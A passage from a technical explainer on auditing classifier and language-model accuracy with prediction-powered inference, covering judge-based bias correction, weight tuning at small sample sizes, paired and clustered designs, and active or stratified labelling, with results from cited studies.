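The auditor estimates q₁ and q₀ from her labelled sample. Any error in them is divided by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is close to zero when the judge is barely better than chance. On the audit's 400 labels, this correction has a standard error of about 1.35 points with the running judge and 4.1 points with the weak one, against 1.5 from the labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two methods in simulations where sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, 70% or 80%. Both had close to nominal coverage, but at 60% the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as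 the tuned prediction-powered ones.

### The classifier as its own judge

An auditor without a judge gains nothing by using the filter's own chosen categories as the judge. The filter always agrees with its own decisions, so it amounts to a judge that passes every message, and the estimate equals the labelled accuracy for any λ. A second classifier carries information because it sometimes disagrees with the filter, and the filter is more likely to be wrong on those messages.

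The filter's confidence scores can help because they vary from message to message. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the ideal prediction is proportional to the expected outcome given the input. In an audit, that expected outcome is the chance that the filter is right on a particular message, which the confidence score estimates. If the scores are calibrated, Cov(Z, Ẑ) equals Var(Ẑ), so λ* is 1/(1 + r) and ρ² is Var(Ẑ)/Var(Z). The gain then depends only on how much the scores vary. If a filter is right 90% of the time and gives every message a 90% score, its scores are perfectly calibrated but provide no gain.

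Suppose instead that the filter is 98% confident on four messages in five and 58% confident on the rest, and that both figures are accurate. Its accuracy is still 90%. The variance of the scores is 0.0256, ρ² is 0.28, and 400 labels are as informative as 557 would be without the predictions. This gain is useful and adds no cost, but it is much smaller than the gain from the judge in the running example.

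Confidence scores are often badly calibrated, but this matters less here than for the label-free estimators. Suppose the same filter reports 99.9% and 80% instead of 98% and 58%. The scores still separate the safer messages from the riskier ones, so the correlation is unchanged. They understate the gap between the two groups by about half, so the best weight λ rises to 1.99 to compensate. Some software restricts λ to between 0 and 1, which here would reduce the effective sample size from 557 to 508. *PPI++* notes that estimating a mean does not require the restriction, and Eyre and Madras omit it, though they suspect it helps on some data by preventing overestimates of λ.

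With more than two levels of confidence, a straight line may fit the relationship between score and accuracy poorly, and changing the weight λ cannot correct this. Eyre and Madras therefore fit an S-shaped curve to the labelled examples and use its output in place of λẐ. The bias correction works as before, with the caveat that the auditor has now fitted the judge to her own labels.

If recipients disagree with the filter for reasons unrelated to the message's text, the text can't be used to predict those mistakes. Even the best possible judge then has a low correlation with Z, and the auditor has to buy labels.

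### The price of estimating the weight

So far the auditor has known λ*. In practice she estimates it from the sample by dividing the covariance on the labelled messages by (1 + r) times the variance of the verdicts. *PPI++* proves that in large samples the accuracy estimate has the same variance as if she had known λ*. According to its abstract, the resulting intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data".

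That guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it describes the limit as the number of labels grows, but people use predictions mostly when they have few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) works out what happens at a finite n for two versions of the method, assuming an unlimited pool. The single-sample version uses all n labels both to estimate λ and to compute the accuracy. The cross-fit version splits the labels in half, estimates λ on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results.

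When Z and Ẑ follow a joint normal distribution, tuning beats the labels alone exactly when the correlation, ignoring its sign, is above

1/√(n − 2) for the single-sample version, and 1/√(n/2 − 2) for the cross-fit version.

| Labels | Correlation needed, single-sample | Correlation needed, cross-fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
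| 400 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

If the judge's verdicts are independent of the truth, the best weight is zero, but the estimated weight almost never is, so it adds noise to the estimate. Mani and colleagues prove that in this case cross-fitting with n labels multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(n − 2), whatever the distribution. The increase is 11% with 20 labels and 0.5% with 400.

They also derive the exact variance of the cross-fit estimate for any distribution with finite fourth moments. This variance equals the variance from the labels alone, minus the gain from the covariance, plus a loss from misestimating the covariance, plus a small term that arises because each half of the data helps set the other's weight. If the mean squared error of the estimated covariance exceeds the square of the true covariance, tuning the weight gives a higher variance than ignoring the judge.

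By this exact formula, an audit needs more labels before the predictions help than the normal formula suggests. Under the normal formula, the running judge, whose correlation is 0.75, should start to reduce the variance at about 8 labels, and the weak judge at about 21. For their yes-or-no verdicts, the exact formula gives about 33 and 57. With 20 labels, the running judge raises the variance by 37%, which is more than a useless judge would.

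The cause is that the sample contains few wrong decisions. Each half of the sample has 10 labels, and about a third of the time all 10 are for right decisions. The estimated covariance is then zero, and so is the weight. If the judge's verdicts are all correct, the estimated weight is about 1.05 when a half contains one wrong decision and about 1.9 when it contains two. The weight therefore jumps between zero, which gives the judge no influence, and values that are far too large. At 400 labels the problem has mostly gone, but with an unlimited pool they would be worth 821 labels, compared with the 906 that the large-sample formula predicts.

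The single-sample version avoids the drawback of splitting, and in the experiments of Mani and colleagues it tended to have the smaller error. But it has two flaws that matter for a test. The first is a slight bias, which arises because the same chance events shift both the weight and the quantity it multiplies. For the running judge, the bias by their formula is 0.57/n in the filter's favour, which is 0.14 points with 400 labels and 2.9 points with 20.

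The other flaw is that the reported standard error usually treats the estimated λ as if the auditor had fixed it in advance. Mani and colleagues prove that the resulting variance estimate is always below the one calculated from the labels alone, even when the true variance is higher, so a narrower interval is not evidence that the judge helped. In their experiment, predictions from AlphaFold, a protein-structure model, had a correlation of 0.81 with the true outcomes. With 20 labels, 95% intervals from the single-sample version contained the true value 87% of the time. Cross-fit intervals were wider and did not have this shortfall in coverage relative to the labels-only intervals.

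Eyre and Madras had found similar harm in practice. They estimated how often various language models refuse a request, using between a few and a few hundred human labels and 1,000 automatic ones, and repeated each estimate 350 times. Compared with using the human labels alone, tuning cut the average error by about 30% for some language models and raised it by as much as 20% for others. When they compared one case where tuning helped with one where it hurt, the best weights were similar, but the predictions varied twice as much where it helped. The tuned weight is a covariance divided by the variance of the predictions, so a small variance magnifies any error in the covariance. An accurate classifier is prone to this problem, because a judge that agrees with it will pass nearly everything, so the judge's verdicts will vary little.

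Eyre and Madras propose ridge regression as a remedy. It adds a positive constant to the variance in the denominator, which pulls the weight towards zero. They choose the constant by cross-validation on the labelled sample. Where ordinary tuning did 20% worse than the labels alone, both the ridge version and the S-shaped curve did about 10% better. The advantage was largest at around 20 labels and faded as the sample grew and the ridge version became almost the same as ordinary tuning. Shrinking the weight makes the estimate less variable, but it does not by itself guarantee the interval's coverage, because the weight still depends on the labels.

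A simpler option is to fix λ before seeing any labels. The estimate is then exactly unbiased, and the usual variance formula applies. Because the quadratic is symmetric, λ = 0.5 helps whenever the best weight is above 0.25. It would raise the auditor's effective sample size from 400 labels to about 803 with the running judge and 427 with the weak one. These gains are about four-fifths and half, respectively, of those from perfect tuning. To choose between fixed weights and tuning, Mani and colleagues suggest that users write down a plausible range for the judge's accuracy and compute each method's variance across that range. In their illustration, tuning was best across the whole range with 50 labels, but no method was with 20.

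The dispute over whether tuning can hurt is therefore mostly about sample size. With 400 labels, tuning with a useless judge raises the variance of the auditor's estimate by half a percent, while a good judge more than doubles her effective sample size, so tuning is a sensible default. With 20 labels, she needs to know something about the judge beforehand.

### When the judge is almost never wrong

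A very good judge creates a different problem. The labelled sample may contain no disagreement between Z and Ẑ, in which case the estimated rectifier and estimated variance are both zero and the interval is far too narrow. This problem makes the finite-sample method useful. For a judge that errs on 0.5% of messages, the chance of such a sample is 13% with 400 labels and 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, with 200.

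If the judge's errors all favour the filter, an auditor with 200 labels would then approve a filter with exactly 87% accuracy about a third of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. If the errors balanced, the average verdict would be right and the false certainty would do no harm, but the auditor cannot tell from the sample whether they do. Tuning does not protect the auditor, because a judge that looks perfect on the labelled sample gets a weight close to 1.

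The simplest repair uses the probability of seeing no errors, which is (1 − d)ⁿ for a judge with error rate d and a sample of n labels. The largest d for which this probability is at least 5% is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. If the judge agrees with all 200 labels in a sample, we can therefore rule out error rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service that estimates from a sample how many records match a criterion, uses the same argument. When no sampled record matches, the service reports an upper limit of 2.303/n or 1%, whichever is larger, instead of an interval from zero to zero. The 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10, which corresponds to 90% confidence.

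The auditor can turn such a limit into a bound on accuracy. Every disagreement is either a right decision that the judge failed or a wrong one that it passed, so

θ = E[Ẑ] + P(judge fails a right decision) − P(judge passes a wrong decision).

To get a lower bound, she can set the middle term to zero, its smallest possible value, and put an upper limit on the last term. If she allows a 4.5% chance of error for that limit and 0.5% for the average verdict, 200 labels that all agree with the judge give a bound about 1.9 points below the average verdict. The labels alone would typically give a bound 3.5 points below the labelled accuracy, so she keeps much of the benefit of an excellent judge without assuming that it is perfect.

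One or two disagreements require the same care. With one disagreement in 200, the normal approximation gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 1.3% on the judge's error rate, while the exact limit is about 2.35%. The exact limit comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes as the set of all rates that a binomial test would not reject. This interval is guaranteed to have at least the stated coverage, but it is somewhat wider as a result.

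Other intervals for a proportion are somewhat narrower than Clopper–Pearson. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares them by simulation over many sample sizes and true rates. The normal interval's coverage was consistently below the nominal 95%. The Wilson interval, which uses the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one, usually had coverage within 2.5 points of 95%. Its worst coverage was 89%, at 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. Coverage of the Agresti–Coull interval, which is similar to Wilson's but simpler, never fell below 92.5%. Only Clopper–Pearson guarantees a type-I error of at most 5%, and the paper finds that its extra width is modest. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies several of these intervals to a judge's true and false positive rates, and uses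 them to limit the range of its accuracy estimate.

The betting interval that Angelopoulos and colleagues use for finite samples also avoids false certainty. Its stakes depend on a running estimate of the variance, which starts as if one observation had already shown a variance of 1/4 and so never reaches zero. Each stake is also capped, which limits how fast evidence can build up. After 200 labels without a disagreement, the two-sided 95% betting interval for the rectifier extends about 3.6 percentage points either side of zero, while Clopper–Pearson gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of disagreement at the same level. The betting interval is wider here because its cap is half the largest stake the method could safely allow. But it also works for confidence scores and other predictions that are not simply yes or no, where the binomial argument does not apply.

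Labelling messages where the judge is likely to be wrong would produce more disagreements, but would not by itself make the normal approximation reliable. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to choose adaptively which items to label, reports severe undercoverage on one of its datasets and attributes it to the difficulty of handling rare events with a limited number of labels.

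## Gains measured on image classifiers and language models

The large-sample formula ties the gain from a well-chosen weight to the correlation ρ between the judge's predictions and the truth. Most published experiments report the gain and leave out the correlation, but the formula also works backwards. If predictions multiply the effective sample size by g, then

ρ² = (1 + r)(1 − 1/g).

With a very large pool, a gain of 50% implies a squared correlation of one third, and a doubling implies one half. This conversion allows comparisons between experiments with different models, judges and sample sizes.

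### Image classifiers and their own confidence

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied the method to model accuracy and called it autoevaluation. They tested five ResNet image classifiers, with 18 to 152 layers, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They used each classifier's confidence in its chosen category as the judge. In each of 250 trials, they drew a small random sample of images as the labelled set and treated the rest as the pool.

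The real image classifiers' predictions raised the effective sample size by about 50%, which implies a ρ² of about one third, slightly higher than the 0.28 for the invented filter with confidence levels of 98% and 58%. Full and tuned weights gave almost the same results, as the formula predicts for well-calibrated scores and a large pool.

With 10,000 labels, using predictions narrowed the 90% intervals from 1.37 points to 1.19. The gain fell to 29%, partly because the pool was now only four times as large as the labelled sample. A ρ² of one third would give a gain of 36% at that ratio. The intervals contained the true accuracy 93% of the time, with or without predictions. This is above the nominal 90% because the 10,000 labelled images were a fifth of the images that defined the true accuracy.

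Boyeau and colleagues also ranked the five classifiers, counting two as tied if their intervals overlapped after a correction for multiple comparisons. The tuned estimates gave rankings much closer to the true order than the labels alone did.

### Language models as judges

For language models, Boyeau and colleagues used 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. They estimated the strength of 20 models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends on the difference between their scores. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, predicted each vote. The effective sample size rose by 20% to 25%, and the tuned 90% intervals had 90% coverage. If the formula for a mean roughly applies here, these gains imply a ρ² between 0.17 and 0.20. With 200 labels and other judges, the gains ranged from 20% to 35%.

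These results are now mainly of historical interest. The audited models date from 2023 and 2024, and the analysis treats the votes as a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such work assumes the choice of models to compare does not depend on earlier votes. A leaderboard that picks its next pair based on past results breaks that assumption.

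*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of whether correction is worthwhile for a team that already has the judge's scores. It used three sets of human preferences, with 648, 2,870 and 2,017 items, and collected labels for a quarter of each. Two language models, Mistral and Qwen, scored every item. Correcting the estimate with these scores cut its mean squared error by 5% to 38%, which is equivalent to having 1.06 to 1.62 times as many labels.

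The team could also use the scores before buying any labels, by sorting the items into ten bins by score and labelling the same share of each bin. This alone cut the error by 7% to 38%, almost the same range, because both methods rely on how the scores separate good answers from bad ones. After binning, even the best possible linear correction, with weights computed from all the human labels, cut the error by only another 1.0% to 3.5%. When Liu and colleagues estimated the weights from the sample, as a real team would have to, the correction raised the error by 0.2% to 1.0% in all eight preference comparisons.

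Their other dataset is closer to an accuracy audit. It contains 19 systems that answer 1,000 questions and cite evidence, and the outcome is whether the evidence supports the answer. The judge, AutoAIS, checks this automatically. With 250 labels for each system, binning by AutoAIS's scores was equivalent to having 1.5 times as many labels for one system and almost 3 times as many for another. Further correction again added at most about 5%.

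A judge's sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀ are enough to predict such gains in advance. With yes-or-no verdicts,

ρ² = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)² × θ(1 − θ)/(p(1 − p)),

where p is the average verdict. The judge that Lee and colleagues simulated, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, has a ρ² of 0.36 when the audited model is 75% accurate. It therefore multiplies the labels by 1.56 if the pool is large. At 90% accuracy, the same judge multiplies them by only 1.32.

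On the law questions in Fiedler's study, the gain would be close to zero. The judge seems to have approved Gemma's wrong answers about as often as its right ones, so its verdicts say almost nothing about which answers were right. A rectifier would remove the bias, but the interval would be no narrower than one from the labels alone. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, the size and design of the labelled sample, and which sources of randomness the final interval covers. Readers can use the two rates to work out whether the judge was worth using.

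### Certifying compressed models

Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, measured the gain by the decision it leads to instead of by interval width. They made smaller versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B by storing its weights with fewer bits. They wanted to find the smallest version whose performance on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA was at most 10% below the original's, with at most a 10% chance of approving a version that fell short. They tested the versions from largest to smallest, which keeps the overall error rate at 10%.

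The judge was a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which was also compressed to lower its quality. The experiments used 100 to 300 labels with a pool three times as large, or 150 labels with a pool five times as large. They compared three tests, all valid at any sample size: one that used labels alone, one that gave the judge full weight, and an adaptive test that tries ten weights between 0 and 1 and shifts towards those that have produced the most evidence so far.

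None of the three tests exceeded the permitted loss of performance. With the judge at full precision or at about 6 bits, the adaptive test approved smaller models than either of the other two. With the judge at 4 bits, it did about as well as the labels alone, while the full-weight test could choose a larger model than the labels alone. The small pool partly explains this. For right-or-wrong outcomes and a pool three times the size of the labelled sample, full weight helps only if the audited model's accuracy differs by more than 67 percentage points between the answers the judge passes and those it fails. With a large pool, the difference must exceed 50 points.

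The second experiment was a search for the shortest of 25 prompt templates that met an accuracy target, using 200 labels and a pool of 1,800. The adaptive test outperformed both alternatives regardless of how many examples the judge's prompt contained.

Park and colleagues also simulate a model that errs on 10% of items, tested against a limit of 12%, with ten unlabelled items for every label. The variance formula from the fixed-sample method accounts well for where their weights settle:

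| Judge's verdicts correct | Weight the adaptive test favoured | Best weight by the formula | Gain at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 0.9 | 0.83 | 5.4 times the labels |
| 90% | about 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.55 times |
| 70% | about 0 | 0.15 | 1.06 times |

At full weight, a judge that is right 90% of the time would leave this auditor with 17% fewer effective labels than she collected. The two methods match because, by an approximation in the paper, the number of labels the betting test needs grows with the variance of each corrected observation divided by the square of the margin, so reducing the variance also reduces the number of labels needed. The proof that the adaptive test needs no more labels than competing tests applies only when the permitted type-I error is small enough.

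### Two models on the same questions

An auditor often has to choose between two classifiers. Suppose the current spam filter is 90% accurate and a rival is 87% accurate. Both are right on 85% of messages, only the current filter is right on 5%, only the rival is right on 2%, and both are wrong on 8%. For each message, let D be the current filter's correctness minus the rival's. Then D has mean 0.03, the difference in accuracy, and variance 0.07 − 0.03² = 0.0691.

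If the auditor tests both filters on the same 400 labelled messages, the standard error of the difference is 1.31 points. If she tests each on a separate set of 400, it is 2.25 points, because the effects of messages that are easy or hard for both filters no longer cancel out. Her chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided 5% test is 74% with the shared set and 38% with separate sets, which also require twice as many labels.

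A judge that predicts each message's true category can also tighten the paired estimate, but only through the 7% of messages on which the filters disagree, because it scores both filters the same wherever they agree. If it is right on 80% of those messages, ρ² is 0.36 and the power rises to 88%. If it is right on 65%, ρ² is only 0.09. The messages on which the filters disagree are probably harder than average, so a judge with high overall accuracy may do little to show which filter is better.

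This pattern appears in machine translation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares 11 to 17 translation systems on each of six datasets from the WMT shared tasks, an annual competition. It uses human quality ratings as the outcomes and 25 to 35 automatic metrics as the judges. With a large pool, the share of human ratings that a metric saves equals the squared correlation between the human score differences and the metric's score differences. Across the six datasets, the average correlation was 0.27 to 0.43 for the scores of single systems but only 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between two systems.

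On one dataset, the best metric reduced the number of ratings needed by 15.5%, equivalent to having 1.18 times as many labels, and the tenth best reduced it by 9%. Even with predictions, pairing (using the same inputs for both systems) was the better design. Using separate inputs increased the variance by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

Gao and colleagues also checked coverage, using 20 to 200 labels and a pool of 800. The 95% intervals from GEMBA scores alone, which come from prompting a language model for a rating, contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction, coverage was close to 95% and the intervals were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

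The test performed worse than the intervals. In simulations with 20 labels and no true difference, the usual prediction-powered test rejected the null hypothesis 7% to 12% of the time instead of 5%. A version given the true variances and covariance rejected it 4% to 5% of the time, so most of the excess came from estimating these quantities. Mani and colleagues had described this weakness.

Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test for small samples. The test computes the estimated difference, then repeats the following 1,000 times: it randomly flips the sign of each item's human and metric differences together, re-estimates the weight and recomputes the estimate. The p-value is essentially the share of flipped datasets whose estimate is at least as large as the real one. The test's type-I error in the same simulations was about 5%. It requires the pairs of differences to be symmetric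 about their mean. For right-or-wrong outcomes and yes-or-no verdicts, the judge must therefore make the same errors about both models, which is doubtful if it prefers one model's style.

A judge that favours one model can also produce a false winner. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest bias left after correction can reverse their order. He advises reporting how much the judge's quality, measured by q₀ + q₁ − 1, differs between the two models. A large difference suggests that they should not share one correction. Liu and colleagues found cases where lower error in the scores of individual systems went with worse selection of the best one, because a ranking depends on the errors in the differences between scores.

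### Questions that share a source

The usual standard error is too small when labelled examples come in groups, such as messages from one sender. Suppose the auditor's 400 labelled messages consist of 10 from each of 40 senders, and the correlation between the filter's correctness on two messages from the same sender is 0.3. The variance of the labelled accuracy is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what the usual formula gives. The standard error is 2.9 points instead of 1.5, and a nominal 95% interval that ignores the grouping covers the true accuracy about 69% of the time.

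Predictions do not remove this problem. In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, Broska and Howes (2026) studied television news in which a face-recognition system labeled the politicians on screen. Ordinary prediction-powered intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time. Their corrected intervals can reach the nominal 95%.

The correction treats the group, or cluster, as the unit. For each cluster, let A be the sum of the labelled outcomes' deviations from the mean. Let B be the corresponding sum for the predictions, in which each labelled item counts with weight 1 and each unlabelled item with weight −r. The variance of the estimate is then proportional to

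Var(A) − 2λ Cov(A, B) + λ² Var(B),

with the variances taken across clusters. The best weight is Cov(A, B)/Var(B), and the predictions remove a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation between A and B. When every cluster has one member, this reduces to the earlier formula. The method also handles clusters in which only some items have labels, where the labelled sample and the pool are no longer independent. It requires independent clusters, random labelling within each of them, and many clusters.

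Grouping can change the gain as well as the interval. At a weight of 0.72, the running judge multiplies the effective number of the auditor's labels by 2.2 if the errors left after correction are as strongly grouped as the filter's own mistakes, with a correlation of 0.3. If the judge consistently misreads certain senders and the correlation rises to 0.6, the factor drops to 1.3. If the judge recognises the senders that the filter handles badly and the correlation falls to 0.1, the factor is about 4.

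The same care applies when the items are parts of one answer or repeated answers to one question. *LUCID* (2026), which evaluates the steps of language models' reasoning, adds up the errors within each problem before computing a variance, and keeps all the steps of a problem in the same fold when it trains a predictor on the labels. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole questions when a model has answered each one several times. These methods need enough groups that no single group dominates. For small grouped evaluations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found no suitable ready-made method outside Bayesian statistics and used a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy.

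### Which tasks and judges gave useful gains

The weakest gains come from a setting where the judge had little information. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025), language models predicted people's survey answers from their demographic details and, in some versions, their past answers. The study estimated average answers rather than model accuracy, but it used the same estimator, with 100 human responses. Giving the predictions full weight reduced the effective sample size in all 12 combinations of method and survey question, by 14% to 73%. Tuned weights raised it by 1% to 14%.

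The smallest of those increases may not be real. With 100 labels, even predictions unrelated to the truth have a squared sample correlation of about 1% on average, which lowers the estimated variance by about 1%.

| Source | Audited | Judge | Gain in effective labels | Implied ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Question-answering systems, evidence for answers | AutoAIS | 1.5 to 3 times for two of the systems, from binning | 0.32 to 0.66 |
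| Boyeau and colleagues | Five ResNets, accuracy | Own confidence | About 1.5 times; 1.29 with 10,000 labels | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Liu and colleagues | Language models, human preference | Mistral, Qwen | 1.06 to 1.62 times | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| Boyeau and colleagues | Twenty language models, human preference | GPT-4o mini | 1.20 to 1.25 times | 0.17 to 0.20 |
| Gao and colleagues | Pairs of translation systems, one dataset | Best of the metrics | 1.18 times | 0.16 |
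| Krsteski and colleagues | Survey answers | Language models | 1.01 to 1.14 times | 0.01 to 0.12 |

The gains were largest where the outcome was a fact the judge could check, such as whether a cited passage supports an answer. Confidence scores gave image classifiers a moderate gain at no extra cost. Gains were smaller for preferences, probably because people disagree about them, and even an ideal judge can't predict how a particular person will vote. Gains were smallest for differences between two systems and for people's opinions.

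The judge in the running example, with a ρ² of 0.56, is therefore near the top of the measured range, and an auditor planning her first audit should expect a smaller gain. In the test against the 87% threshold, a gain of 1.2 times would raise the power from 64% to 71%, and a gain of 1.5 times would raise it to 79%.

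## Choosing which examples to label

So far the auditor has given every message the same chance of being labelled, so most of her 400 labels go to messages the judge gets right, where the correction Z − Ẑ is zero. She would learn more by concentrating on messages where the judge is likely to be wrong. But when she labelled only the messages where the judge had marked the classifier wrong, her estimate of the accuracy was 114.5%, so she has to choose messages in a way that lets her remove the resulting bias.

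### Unequal chances and their correction

The auditor can toss a weighted coin for each message. Let x stand for everything she knows about a message before labelling it, including the judge's verdict. Let π(x) be the probability of a label that she sets for it, and let ξ be 1 if the coin selects the message and 0 if not. The estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) × the sum over the pool of [Ẑ + (Z − Ẑ) × ξ/π(x)].

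An unlabelled message contributes only the judge's verdict. If a message had a 1-in-50 chance of being labelled and was labelled, its correction is multiplied by 50 to account for the 49 similar messages that, on average, went unlabelled. This is called inverse-probability weighting.

The estimate is unbiased for any such π. Given x, the coin does not depend on Z, and ξ averages π(x), so

E[(Z − Ẑ) × ξ/π(x) | x] = E[Z − Ẑ | x] × π(x)/π(x) = E[Z − Ẑ | x].

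Averaging over all messages gives E[θ̂] = E[Ẑ] + E[Z − Ẑ] = θ.

The proof divides by π(x), so π(x) must be above zero wherever the judge might be wrong. Suppose ordinary mail makes up 80% of messages and the auditor never labels any of it. If the judge wrongly marks the filter correct on 1% of that mail, the accuracy estimate is 0.8 percentage points too high, however many other messages she labels.

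If π(x) is the same for every message, this estimate is the earlier prediction-powered estimate at full weight, except that the number of labels varies a little around 400. The standard error for both the interval and the test is the standard deviation of the N bracketed terms divided by √N.

### Where a label does most good

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use this estimator with a machine-learning model as the judge. Its variance is

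(1/N) × (Var(Z) + E[(Z − Ẑ)² × (1/π(x) − 1)]).

Let s(x)² be the judge's expected squared error on messages like x. The only part of the variance that depends on the choice of π is E[s²/π], and the budget fixes the average of π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(E[s])² = (E[(s/√π) × √π])² ≤ E[s²/π] × E[π],

with equality when π is proportional to s. The best rule therefore labels each message in proportion to the typical size of the judge's error on it. With yes-or-no verdicts, s² is the chance that the judge errs, so a group in which it errs four times as often should get labels at twice the rate.

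In the running example, the judge errs on 4.7% of messages. Suppose it errs on 1% of ordinary mail, which makes up 80% of messages, and on 19.5% of newsletters and promotions, which make up the rest. Uniform labelling gives about 320 labels to ordinary mail and 80 to newsletters and promotions, and the standard error is 1.09 points, as before. The best rule sets the labelling probability π to 0.59% for ordinary mail, or about 190 labels, and to 2.62% for newsletters and promotions, or about 210 labels. The standard error falls to 0.85 points, and the power of the test against the 87% threshold rises by about ten points, to 97%. Uniform labelling would need about 660 labels to match that precision.

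With a large pool, targeted labelling needs (E[s])²/E[s²] times as many labels as uniform labelling, which is 60% here. If the judge erred equally often on every kind of message, this fraction would be 1 and targeting would save no labels. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* that yes-or-no outcomes leave limited room for the error rate to vary, because a judge that is rarely wrong has an error rate close to zero on almost all messages.

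They also derive the best rule when the judge costs money and π cannot exceed 1. The rule labels examples with probability proportional to s up to a threshold, and labels every example above it. In a comparison of two language models on Chatbot Arena data, they took the majority verdict of one automatic rater as the truth and used a much smaller model as the judge. Their targeted rule reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget needed to label everything. A well-chosen uniform rate did nearly as well, so most of the saving came from using the judge at all. Targeting helped more when they kept only the comparisons on which the small model was most certain or least certain.

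### How many labels targeting saves

For a yes-or-no outcome, Zrnic and Candès set the uncertainty to 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability. This is highest when p is one half. For a numerical outcome, they train a second model to predict the size of the first one's errors. They compared targeted labelling with uniform labelling that used the same predictions, and with using labels alone. The savings below are the extra labels each alternative needed to produce 90% intervals of the same width.

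| Quantity estimated | Saved against labels alone | Saved against uniform labelling with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relationship between age and income in California | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20% to 25% |

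Coverage was close to 90% throughout. The middle column combines the benefit of the predictions with that of targeting, so the last column is more relevant to choosing which examples to label. A 25% saving is equivalent to a third more labels. None of these experiments tests a classifier's accuracy, but the approval rates, like accuracy, are averages of yes-or-no outcomes.

The method also works without a ready-made judge. The auditor can go through the messages one at a time and retrain the judge and the labelling rule as labels arrive, provided that both have been trained only on earlier messages when she tosses the coin for each new one. Zrnic and Candès started with a model trained on only ten survey responses. When they left that model fixed, targeting did worse than uniform labelling on the Biden and Trump questions. When they retrained it after every 100 new responses, targeting saved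 about 30% to 35% of the labels relative to uniform labelling.

### Labelling by group

Survey statisticians usually get unequal chances by dividing the population into groups, called strata, and fixing how many labels each receives. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combine this with the weighted estimate. They compute a separate estimate in each stratum, with its own λ, and add them up in proportion to each stratum's share w of the population:

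θ̂ = the sum over strata of w × θ̂(λ) for that stratum.

The best number of labels for a stratum is proportional to w times the stratum's standard deviation of Z − λẐ, which is the stratum version of the rule above. If each stratum gets labels in proportion to its size, the variance in large samples is never higher than without strata. It is lower unless the average outcome and the average prediction are each the same in every stratum.

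A separate λ for each stratum lets the auditor rely on the judge for ordinary mail and discount it for newsletters. Fixing the number of labels in each stratum also prevents an unlucky draw with too many newsletters. She must be able to draw from each stratum, so the method does not directly suit labels she already has.

Fisch and colleagues formed ten strata from the judge's scores and estimated the spread in each from the judge's confidence. They tested the method on summaries of documents, answers with supporting evidence, and images of galaxies. At best, using strata increased the reduction in interval width, compared with labels alone, from 10% to 20% for the summaries, from 20% to 30% for the answers and from 25% to 35% for the galaxies. They also report that 300 human ratings of the summaries were about as informative as 600 ratings without predictions. That would require an interval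 29% narrower than with labels alone, so the claim is generous compared with the 20% reduction for the summaries. Giving more labels to the uncertain strata accounted for about ten percentage points of the reduction for the galaxies, but it helped less for the two language tasks.

### Active testing

A separate line of work, called active testing, reached similar ideas from machine learning. It draws a fixed number of labels from a pool, one at a time and without replacement, and its target is the model's average loss on that pool. Farquhar and colleagues had devised the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, to correct for chosen examples during training, and *Active Testing* (2021) applied it to evaluation. If the m-th of n labels goes to a message that had probability q of being chosen at that step, its loss gets the weight

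v = 1 + ((N − n)/(N − m)) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1).

When messages are chosen uniformly, q is 1/(N − m + 1), every weight is 1, and the estimate is an ordinary average. A message with twice the uniform chance gets a weight of about one half when the pool is large. The best q is proportional to the loss, which is unknown before labelling, so a second model, the surrogate, predicts it.

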